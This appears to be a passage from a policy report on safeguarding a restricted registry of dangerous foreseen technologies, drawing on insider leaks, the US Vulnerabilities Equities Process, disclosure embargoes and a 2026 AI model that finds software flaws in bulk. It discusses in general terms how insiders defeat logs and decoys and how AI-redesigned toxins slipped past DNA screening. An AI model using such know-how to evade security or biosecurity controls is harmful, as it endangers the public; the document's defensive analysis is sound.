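Both convicted thieves had their employers' trust. Schulte acted after a quarrel at work. Williams says he was suffering from depression, burnout and money troubles, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The OPCW's Inspector A, who showed restricted documents to outsiders, believed that his organization had reached the wrong conclusion. Any of these motives could have arisen after the person was hired, so a constant yearly rate describes insider risk poorly. The CIA's inquiry found that its medical, personnel and security offices had not always put warning signs together. A custodian should therefore review readers when their circumstances change, and give them a safe way to ask for help or dispute an entry.

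### What the controls can and cannot do

An access log records who opened or changed an entry, and when. Cryptographic signatures make tampering detectable. The log is most useful after a leak, because it narrows down what the thief could have taken. The CIA had no log it could rely on, and its highest estimate of how much data was stolen was almost 200 times its lowest. Schulte's deletion of log files shows why the registry's administrators should not control the only copy of the log. Even a perfect log would not show whether a reader had photographed the screen or remembered what was on it.

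Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads just before someone leaves a job or a login from an unexpected country. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that operators lack good records of normal activity to compare it with. A small registry would have even less data. If 50 readers each used it on 100 days a year, and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those days, it would raise 50 false alarms a year. If 0.2 per cent of readers leaked each year, there would be one leaker every ten years on average. Even if the software caught every leaker, only about one alarm in 500 would be real, and staff might stop taking alarms seriously. The software would also be unlikely to flag someone who opens only the entries their task requires, or a manager like Williams whose seniority explains almost any request.

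A decoy is a fake entry that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to open it is suspicious. For biological data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest records that look realistic but contain a subtle impossibility, such as a protein that would not fold. Decoys work best against intruders who browse. They don't catch people who know which entries are fake, including the insiders with the widest access. An honest reader might also find a decoy and waste money defending against it. In a registry of imagined technologies, a specialist who invents a plausible fake catastrophe might accidentally describe a real one.

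Watermarks are hidden marks that differ between copies, so that investigators can trace a leaked copy to the reader who received it. One method for genetic data gives each copy a different DNA spelling of the same protein. Bloomfield and colleagues want marks that nobody can erase or plant to incriminate someone else, which current techniques do not guarantee. The mark in a registry entry would be in its wording, so a thief could take the idea without the mark. Investigators also cannot trace a stolen copy that never surfaces.

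A two-person rule prevents any authorized person from carrying out an action alone. If each person had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of being corrupt in a given year, both would be corrupt in only one pair in 250,000. Real colleagues are less independent, and they tend to approve one another's requests out of habit. Applying the rule to reading would require a second reader for every entry, so more people would know what it contains. A custodian would do better to apply it to copying files, changing permissions and editing logs, which the second person can approve without seeing any contents. Schulte would then have needed an accomplice to restore his own privileges.

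Splitting the entries among readers limits how much each leak exposes, though it does not prevent leaks. At the assumed rate, about two of the 50 readers would leak over 20 years. If each could open 4 of the 200 entries, they would expose at most 8, whereas if every reader could open every entry, the first leak could expose all 200. The CIA's inquiry found that most of its sensitive tools were not divided in this way and that users shared administrators' passwords. It judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, partly because that folder was better protected and partly because it was too large to copy easily. Somebody still has to maintain the whole system, however the custodian splits the entries.

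### All the worst ideas in one place

A registry saves a thief the work of searching. If 200 laboratories each hold one dangerous idea and each has a 1 per cent chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 87 per cent, and the average loss is two ideas. If one registry holds all 200 ideas and cuts the chance of theft to 0.1 per cent, the average loss falls to 0.2 ideas a year, which looks like a strong case for centralizing.

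That case applies only if thieves try no harder to rob a registry than a laboratory. A foreign intelligence service that would never bother with 200 laboratories might spend years on one registry. If its efforts raise the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the average loss is again two ideas a year, but all 200 would be stolen at once, about once a century. Defenders who could cope with two new threats a year would have to deal with 200 in the same week. Some of the stolen ideas would exist only because the custodian had asked analysts to think of them.

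Prices for software exploits give a rough idea of what a stolen entry might sell for. Williams's total of up to $4 million for eight components is an average of up to $500,000 each, and an exploit loses much of its value once the manufacturer repairs the flaw. An entry about a future weapon might stay valuable for decades. The custodian can make the registry less attractive to thieves by recording fewer full mechanisms, storing the index separately from the entries, and destroying entries that no longer serve a purpose. The CIA's network, by contrast, had left old data available to users indefinitely.

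### What to do after a leak

The custodian should begin by assuming that the thief knows everything the compromised account could reach, even if the logs show less. CISA took roughly this approach when it notified every participant in the chemical programme, although it had no evidence that data had left the system. The custodian also has to cut off access, preserve the logs and change the keys. Leaks may continue even after an arrest, as when Schulte used smuggled phones to email classified information to a reporter while awaiting trial.

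Next, staff should rank the exposed entries by how soon somebody could use them, rather than by severity alone. A terrible weapon that needs 15 years of research is less urgent than a smaller one that works with equipment already on sale. The ranking should also account for how long a defence would take to develop, as in these invented cases.

| Exposed entry | Time a thief would need | Time a defence would need | First response |
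|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 2 months | Start the defence immediately |
| B | 2 years | 6 years | Restrict the materials while work on the defence begins |
| C | 15 years | 5 years | Fund a defence through normal channels |

Entry A comes first because the defenders have only a month to spare. Entry B is also urgent, since no defence can be ready in time. The custodian should write these estimates when it creates each entry, because there will be no time for research after a theft. The CIA's inquiry criticized the agency's hackers for building weapons without preparing "mitigation packages" in case the weapons leaked.

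The people who can defend against an entry need to hear about it quickly. The NSA's warning led Microsoft to fix the flaw about a month before the tool became public. However, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency had reportedly exploited the flaw for five years under the government's policy of keeping some flaws secret. For a foreseen technology, the warning might go to customs officers, suppliers of a key material, vaccine developers or research councils. Each should learn only what it needs to act, because warnings can leak too, as they have from software vendors' early-warning programmes.

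Practical problems can delay warnings after a leak. CISA's letter telling chemical plants that an intruder might have seen their security plans is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion (CISA, 2024). CISA could not write to the vetted workers directly because it had never collected their addresses, so it had to ask the plants to pass the message on. A custodian should keep an up-to-date list of whom to warn about each entry, stored separately from the entries.

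The hardest decision is whether to confirm the leak publicly. A custodian that does so tells every other would-be attacker that the stolen files are genuine and worth finding. Hagen's NSA examples suggest that people often ignore an unproven leak, and an official statement could supply the proof. If the thief has kept the entries private and a few organizations can mount the defence, the custodian should normally warn those organizations in confidence and say nothing in public.

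Silence becomes harder to justify once the contents are circulating and many people have to act. By then attackers can test the files, so confirmation gives them little, while defenders may not realize how serious the danger is. In May 2017, according to The Hill's *NSA warned Microsoft about vulnerability connected to ‘Wanna Cry’*, the government still had not publicly acknowledged that the NSA had developed the tool used in the attack. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it. The International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* faults the NSA for failing to tell the public clearly how dangerous the flaw was. A blunt official warning might have persuaded more owners to install the fix, though nobody can say how many.

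A custodian can also confirm that a breach happened without confirming that any particular document is real. CISA did this when it listed the kinds of data at risk without describing any plant's weaknesses. For a registry, even that statement would reveal that the registry exists, so the custodian should agree in advance on the wording and on who may release it. There may be little time to do this after a leak, since the people behind WannaCry needed only about four weeks to turn a published tool into a worldwide attack.

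## Telling those who could fix the danger: the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

An agency that discovers a software flaw can tell the maker, who then repairs it for everyone, including the people the agency spies on. Or it can keep quiet and use the flaw, which leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds it. The NSA reportedly kept quiet for years about the flaw later used in the WannaCry attack. Since 2010 the United States has had a formal procedure for making this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" is government jargon for the interests an agency has at stake. A registry's custodian would face a similar choice over every entry describing a danger that someone outside could help fix.

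The procedure was secret at first. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, the NSA denied a press report that it had known about the flaw for years, and the White House published some of the questions that officials ask before keeping a flaw secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the policy and obtained a redacted copy. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House released a charter, which is still the fullest public account of the process.

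### From submission to appeal

The charter makes disclosure the default. An agency may keep a flaw secret only if the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter covers flaws the government has discovered since February 2010 that are not publicly known.

The Equities Review Board makes the decisions and meets monthly. Its members come from the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice, and the NSA and Cyber Command through Defense. The NSA, which has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret, also runs the secretariat and keeps the records.

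| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency describes the flaw and the affected products, and recommends disclosing or restricting it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | The secretariat alerts the other members | One business day |
| Response | Agencies with a stake agree or disagree with the recommendation | Five business days |
| Talks | Agencies that disagree try to settle the matter with the submitter | Seven business days |
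| Decision | The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote | The monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency tells the maker | Seven business days, where possible |
| Review | The board reconsiders each flaw it has kept | Every year |

A vote produces only a preliminary decision. An agency with a stake can appeal it through the committees of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. If nobody objects, the decision becomes final.

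The board also has options between full disclosure and silence. It can pass on protective advice without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, warn American and allied governments in secret, or tell the maker indirectly.

Under the charter, the board judges the case for disclosure by considering how widely people use the product, how much they rely on its security, how badly an attacker could hurt them and how likely an adversary is to find the flaw. It also considers whether the maker would issue a repair and whether enough people would install it, because a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. To judge the case for secrecy, the board considers what the flaw is worth to spies, soldiers and criminal investigators, whether they could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would expose their methods. Finally, it considers how relations with industry and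 foreign governments would be affected if they learned that the US government had known about the flaw. The charter doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two boards could apply it honestly and reach different decisions.

Agencies do not have to submit poorly configured systems to the board, or flaws that their own security researchers already intend to report. More importantly, the charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations, with the details in a classified annex. An agency lists the flaws covered by these exceptions internally and reports them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are.

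Two changes to the process since 2017 are public. In 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, whose holder had directed the process, and other officials took over directing it. In December 2019 Congress required annual reports on the process.

### The published figures

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest, it said, had either been kept secret for national security reasons or been fixed by the products' makers first. The figure did not show how quickly the NSA disclosed flaws, so it could exploit one for years before reporting it and still count it as disclosed. A 2016 estimate by Jason Healey of Columbia University, based on scattered public evidence, suggested that the government kept fewer than ten new flaws a year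 and held dozens in all.

The only official yearly count is in ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years. Those 10 are the best public evidence that reviewing old decisions sometimes reverses them.

ODNI did not say how many flaws the government retained in 2023, so outsiders cannot work out a disclosure rate. The 39 flaws disclosed would be 91 per cent of the total if the board considered 43, but only 28 per cent if it considered 139. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the congressional intelligence committees are supposed to receive a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted, excluded from review and disclosed. The public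 appendices should go back to 2018, but ODNI had released only the one for 2023.

The law also calls for a count of the disclosed flaws that the makers repaired. ODNI said the number is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. This is odd because, under the charter, the agency that reports a flaw should follow up with the maker so that the board can judge whether the response was good enough.

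### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is much safer if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how likely others are to do so.

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 exploits and the flaws behind them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The data came from a private research group, which RAND calls BUSBY and treats as a stand-in for a state's hackers. Ablon and Bogart divided the period into intervals. At the end of each, they calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that others had found and made public, removed those flaws from the group's stock and carried the rest forward with the new ones. The collision rate is the median of these shares.

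Ablon (2017), a security conference presentation, put the rate at which somebody else found and published the same flaw at 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals and 5.7 per cent for one-year intervals. Treating all 14 years as one interval gave 40 per cent. If 5.7 per cent applies every year, the chance that somebody else finds and publishes a flaw within five years is about 25 per cent (1 − 0.943⁵). An agency that kept ten such flaws would have a 44 per cent chance of at least one being found and published in the first year.

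RAND's data do not fit a constant rate of rediscovery very well. At the 90-day rate, only about 16 per cent of flaws would be rediscovered within five years. But the average flaw lasted 6.9 years, and a quarter lasted less than about 18 months. On the exponential curve that RAND used for that average, roughly half would be gone within five years. Some of those losses were not rediscoveries, because software upgrades made some exploits obsolete (The Intercept, 2017). It therefore seems reasonable to treat 25 per cent as a rough middle estimate, with a ceiling near 50 per cent.

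The other study, Harvard Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), counted how often two different parties reported the same serious flaw in widely used software.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
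| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper by Herr and colleagues. The first version, from July 2017, covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 per cent, according to Naked Security, a security news site. The researchers then found that many of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's automated testing system reporting the same bug repeatedly, or from one person filing twice. They checked the records by hand and counted only reports from different parties. The July version had also suggested that rediscovery of the government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revision dropped that claim because nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws the agencies hold.

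Earlier estimates were lower. Herr and colleagues cite a 2005 paper that found a rate of just under 8 per cent in Microsoft's security bulletins, and a 2013 study that found 4.6 per cent for Chrome.

### Why the studies disagree

The gap is widest over short periods. After 90 days, RAND's rate was below 1 per cent, while Herr and colleagues found 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android.

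Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. RAND asked how often a flaw held by one skilled, secretive group turned up in public. The Harvard researchers asked how often any two parties, whatever their skill, reported the same flaw to its maker. Many people look for bugs in Chrome, partly because Google pays for them, and some use the same automated tools. Exploit developers select flaws that will be useful for a long time, which may favour ones that are hard to find. Data from Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for reporting bugs, are consistent with this. Its most serious flaws had duplicate reports 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for the next tier.

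Both datasets also have gaps. RAND's is small, and others cannot check it because it is private. An exploit developer whose flaws became public quickly would have little reason to share its records. The Harvard data are public, but they usually stop when the maker releases a fix, since few people report a bug that is already widely known. This leaves less time to observe duplicates. Record-keeping is also poor. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

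The Harvard rates also cannot simply be compounded over several years, because most duplicate reports arrive early. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of duplicates came within a month of the original report. Compounding an annual rate of 12.7 per cent would give about 49 per cent over five years, but some flaws that nobody else reports in the first few months are probably much harder to find than the rest.

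Neither study measured how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's measure of flaws becoming public is only a proxy for this. Of five serious flaws stolen from the NSA and published in a Shadow Brokers release, one had already turned up in use elsewhere, but five is far too few for a reliable rate.

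The 2017 rates may also be out of date, because AI now finds many flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in its October 2026 update and credited the volume to bug-hunting with language models, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, set a month earlier, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the usual number. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's researchers linked a criminal group's zero-day exploit to AI-assisted development. If many people can search the same code with similar models, someone else is presumably more likely to find a secret flaw, and the software's maker is more likely to fix it by chance. Nobody appears to have repeated either study with recent data.

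### Critics and defenders

The charter is executive policy, so a president can change or ignore it without asking Congress. Days after WannaCry, Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law and made Homeland Security its chair. Congress never passed it. The 2019 reporting law requires the government to count its decisions but does not set rules for making them.

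The exceptions attract the sharpest criticism. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it had nothing to submit for review because it had bought only the use of the method, without the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid the process by buying a tool without asking how it works. Under the 2017 charter, a contract that forbids disclosure can also keep a flaw from the board. The defence is that sellers would stop dealing with an agency that told Apple or Microsoft about everything it bought, since a flaw is worth more when they can sell it again. That may well be true, but the exceptions also mean that government money supports a market in which the next buyer may be hostile.

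*OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (New America, 2017) welcomed the charter but described the process as "highly secretive". Six years later, the published data filled one page. No one on the board represents software companies or foreign users, who run the same flawed programs.

Rob Joyce, the White House coordinator who released the charter, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that they can be used against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had worked for the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, went further in 2016, arguing that disclosure gives up intelligence for a small gain in security, can help foreign governments recognize past operations, and requires restraint that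 rivals will not match.

RAND's results can support either keeping flaws secret or disclosing them. Ablon observed that long lifetimes and few collisions may mean that software contains so many flaws that repairing one protects people very little. But any chance of rediscovery may be too much if the flaw is in a system that hospitals depend on. Trey Herr told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that if the rediscovery rate is as high as his team estimated, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. The disagreement is partly about the rate and partly about how much one flaw is worth to an intelligence agency, which the public cannot judge.

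### China's reporting rule

Under Chinese regulations in force since September 2021, a company that discovers or hears of a security flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules generally forbid anyone from publishing details before a fix is ready, or giving unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. They encourage independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry but don't require it.

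The ministry soon acted on this attitude. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used program, to the American foundation that maintains the program. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

The rule's official purpose is to get flaws repaired in an orderly way, and a government that hears early can protect its own networks. But most repairs take far longer than two days, so officials hold a list of unrepaired flaws in software used across the world. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports reach bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to increased use of zero-days by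 Chinese state hackers. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, and Microsoft could not see inside the ministry.

The American process covers flaws that the government finds itself, while the Chinese rule collects flaws found by anyone. A registry that required scientists to submit dangerous ideas before publishing them would resemble the Chinese system, even with good intentions. Foreign scientists would have reason to withhold their ideas, and governments would have reason to wonder who else was reading them. A voluntary registry would miss more hazards but would not expose its custodian to these suspicions.

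### What a registry could borrow

The charter's default of disclosure would be a good rule for entries about dangers that someone can fix. The custodian should have to justify silence in writing within days, and again every year. The charter's options between disclosure and silence also suit a registry. One is to give advice that protects people without describing the flaw. The registry's version would be an entry that records only defensive needs, which the custodian could send to a vaccine developer or a supplier of a key material.

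The board's membership is a poorer model for a registry. The agencies that want to keep a software flaw secret are also the ones that found it. In a registry, the main reason for secrecy is to keep the hazard from people who would misuse it, so the half of the criteria concerned with intelligence value should mostly disappear. If a defence ministry asks to keep an entry secret because it might want the weapon, the registry's board should treat that request as a reason to exclude the ministry from the vote.

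The analogy is weakest when it comes to repair. A software maker can send a patch to millions of machines, but a future weapon may have no fix at all, and a partial defence such as a vaccine may take years and reach only some people. If others are likely to find a software flaw soon, that is a strong reason to tell the maker, but telling people about a weapon that nobody can stop protects nobody, even if others are likely to find it and the secret will not last.

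| | Somebody can fix it | Nobody can fix it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Others will probably find it soon | Tell the fixer now | Restrict materials and prepare for an attack, since secrecy buys little time |
| Others will probably not find it for years | Tell the fixer, with more time to plan | Keep it secret, fund a defence quietly and review it every year |

In the bottom right-hand case, secrecy is useful because it gives defenders time. If a defence would take six years and the entry has the same 5.7 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery as RAND's flaws, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody else finds the hazard first. If the custodian tells ten specialists who cut the work to three years, and each has the 0.2 per cent yearly chance of leaking assumed earlier, the chance that the hazard gets out before the defence is ready, through rediscovery or a leak, falls to about 21 per cent. Telling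 them is therefore safer than telling nobody, but only because they save so much time. If they saved just a year, the chance would be about 32 per cent, slightly worse than telling nobody.

There is no good reason to expect the 5.7 per cent rediscovery rate to hold for foreseen technologies. Thousands of people search the same browser code, while only a handful may be thinking about a given future weapon. Still, scientists do reach the same results independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and the two teams in the H5N1 dispute finished within months of each other. These cases show that rediscovery happens but not how often, because nobody lists the ideas that only one person ever had.

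A custodian could measure its own rate with RAND's method by checking once a year how many entries had appeared in the open literature since the last count. At 5.7 per cent, about 11 of the hypothetical registry's 200 entries would surface in the first year. A much higher number would mean that secrecy was delaying discovery for less time than the custodian had assumed, and that it should give earlier warning to the people who can prepare defences. Like RAND's figure, the count would miss anyone who had found the same hazard and said nothing.

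## Holding a secret while a defence is prepared: embargoed disclosure

Once a custodian reports a danger to someone who can fix it, both have to keep it secret until the defence is ready. Software researchers have long used such embargoes and have written rules for them, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Biologists have recently borrowed the practice.

### From the first report to publication

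The finder of a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software, or to the maintainers of an open-source program, who are often volunteers. A good report explains the flaw, shows how to trigger it and suggests a repair. If nobody replies, or the flaw affects many companies at once, the finder can bring in a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which knows whom to contact and can pass messages between competitors. Under the AI company Anthropic's policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (March 2026), staff aimed to bring in an outside coordinator after 30 days without a reply.

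The next decision is who else to tell, since other companies may have built the flawed code into their own products. The main distributors of Linux, the open-source operating system, share warnings on a closed mailing list whose rules limit an embargo to 14 days. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, normally refuses to tell affected third parties. According to Google Project Zero (2019), wider sharing has led to a higher risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. As a compromise, the team began a trial in July 2025 of announcing the affected product and the deadline date within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details (Willis 2025).

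The finder sets the deadline at the start, and for years the usual period was 90 days. After the vendor releases a patch, the finder waits a few weeks for users to install it and then publishes the details. Project Zero used to wait 30 days and Anthropic 45. If attackers are already using the flaw, both give the vendor about a week.

### Why vendors get a deadline

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A vendor loses little by waiting if its customers don't know about the flaw, so a set publication date gives it a reason to hurry.

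By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of the 2,131 flaws reported by Google's Project Zero by its deadlines. The team began offering a 14-day grace period in February 2015. From then until July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have put Google's reports ahead of more serious ones from people who set no deadline, as Project Zero acknowledges some did.

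Project Zero argued that publishing an unfixed flaw helped attackers very little, because most of its reports described only one link in a chain of flaws. Anyone able to build the rest could usually have found or bought another flaw instead, and a patch normally arrived soon after a missed deadline. Publishing a registry entry before a defence is ready is much harder to justify, because a new way of causing a catastrophe may have no easy substitute and its defence may not arrive soon.

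### Spectre and Meltdown

The longest embargo that Project Zero lists lasted 216 days from report to publication and covered Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts work on them early. The discarded guesses leave traces that a malicious program can use to infer passwords or other secrets. Spectre and Meltdown affected most of the world's computers, and nobody could replace that many chips, so the makers of operating systems and browsers had to work around the flaws.

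Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other research teams found them independently within months. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, long after the normal deadline. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google were among those that prepared defences in secret.

The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Intel had told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba about the flaws before it told the US government. Intel told Congress that it had not warned the government's computer emergency team before the news broke because it saw no sign that anybody was exploiting the flaws. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of some free operating systems also learned late. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, complained that Intel had kept the Linux distributors apart, so each prepared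 its own fix.

The secret got out because Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change that slowed computers down, with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's chips, with an explanation that pointed to early, speculative access to memory. The technology site The Register published the story on 2 January, and Google and the chip makers released the details the next day, six days early. Some of the first fixes were faulty. Microsoft's update stopped certain AMD computers from starting, and Intel told customers to stop installing one of its updates because it caused unexpected restarts.

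No attack during the embargo has come to light, so seven months of silence probably did protect people. But organizations that had not been told early had only days to do what the insiders had done in months. A registry could easily reveal a hazard in the same way. If an agency suddenly ordered large quantities of one unusual detector, a careful observer might work out why.

### Microsoft's early warnings

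Microsoft deliberately shares unpatched flaws with a much larger group. Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies details of flaws shortly before the monthly patches appear. Attackers study each patch to find the hole it closes, so these companies need their detection tools ready when it is released. Members sign a secrecy agreement.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Within days, code that exploited it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had found the flaw, recognized data from his confidential report in the code, which also contained what looked like Microsoft's internal case number. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from its program for sharing details of flaws with security firms before patches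 are released, for breaking the program's secrecy agreement.

The 2025 case is less clear. A researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Microsoft released patches on 8 July but later traced attempted attacks to 7 July. An executive at the company that runs the contest said that programme members had received details in the preceding two weeks and that a leak was the most likely explanation. The attackers, some of whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into hundreds of organizations. Microsoft investigated whether the programme had leaked, but nobody has publicly proved that it did. Another group could have found the flaw independently, and the first patches were incomplete, which let attackers get round them.

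Microsoft then stopped giving demonstration code to members in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, including China, and gave them written descriptions instead. The company no longer relies on a member's signed promise when it conflicts with the member's legal duty. A registry should likewise check whether each organization it warns could be forced to hand the warning over. If so, the warning should describe the defence the organization needs and leave out the mechanism.

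### The screening patch for redesigned proteins

The best example of an embargo outside software is the study of DNA screening whose restricted files the non-profit IBBIS now holds. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether freely available protein-design software could rewrite a toxin's sequence so that the software that checks DNA orders would miss it, while the protein kept its shape and perhaps its effect. Their simulations suggested that it could.

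They told a small group at the workshop, then assembled a team that included DNA makers, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that they worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies. For ten months the team generated redesigned sequences, ran them through the companies' screening tools, studied which ones got past and improved the tools. The test set contained more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

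Before the repair, the screening tools did not catch the variants consistently. In one early simulation, most redesigned versions of a single toxin might have evaded screening, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team then distributed a patch to DNA companies worldwide. On average, the updated tools caught about 97 per cent of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to keep working.

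Microsoft delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the patch, and the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the project began. Some government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts had wanted full transparency so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others had wanted restraint. The published paper describes the weakness and the results but leaves out the riskiest data and software.

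Nobody made the study's redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been dangerous. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told WBHM that testing them would be a valuable check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out. The patch also works only at companies that screen their orders, and most countries do not require screening.

Several things made this embargo easier than most. The people who knew about the flaw repaired it themselves, in software they could update everywhere within months. They may also have faced few adversaries. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the researchers, told WBHM that his company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. Microsoft's account mentions no fixed deadline, and the researchers may not have needed one, because the companies wanted the repair as much as they did.

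### AI systems that find flaws in bulk

Software embargoes came under severe strain in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws within weeks. Engineers with no security training asked it to look for a flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws it found, so the company could describe very few of them.

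Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before other companies built similar models. At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, maintainers and others, Quartz (2026) reports. Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, had raised concerns that month, and lawmakers worried that restricting disclosure could hinder wider defence, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

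Repair was much slower than discovery. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 75 (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. By 2 November, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. The dashboard also counts 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent of those reviewed as real.

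At least 28,000 candidate flaws remained that no outside firm had reviewed and Anthropic had not reported. Some are surely duplicates or mistakes, but the company now holds something close to a restricted registry, a secret list of possible weaknesses in software that the world relies on, most of them not independently checked. It built up this list while looking for flaws to repair. A registry that used AI to search for dangerous technologies could likewise collect far more entries than its experts could assess or anybody could defend against.

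For each finding on its dashboard, Anthropic publishes a hash, or one-way code, of the full report. Once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the text. A registry's custodian could also publish hashes, to prove years later what an entry contained and when. A full report is too long to guess, but a short entry would need a secret random number added before hashing.

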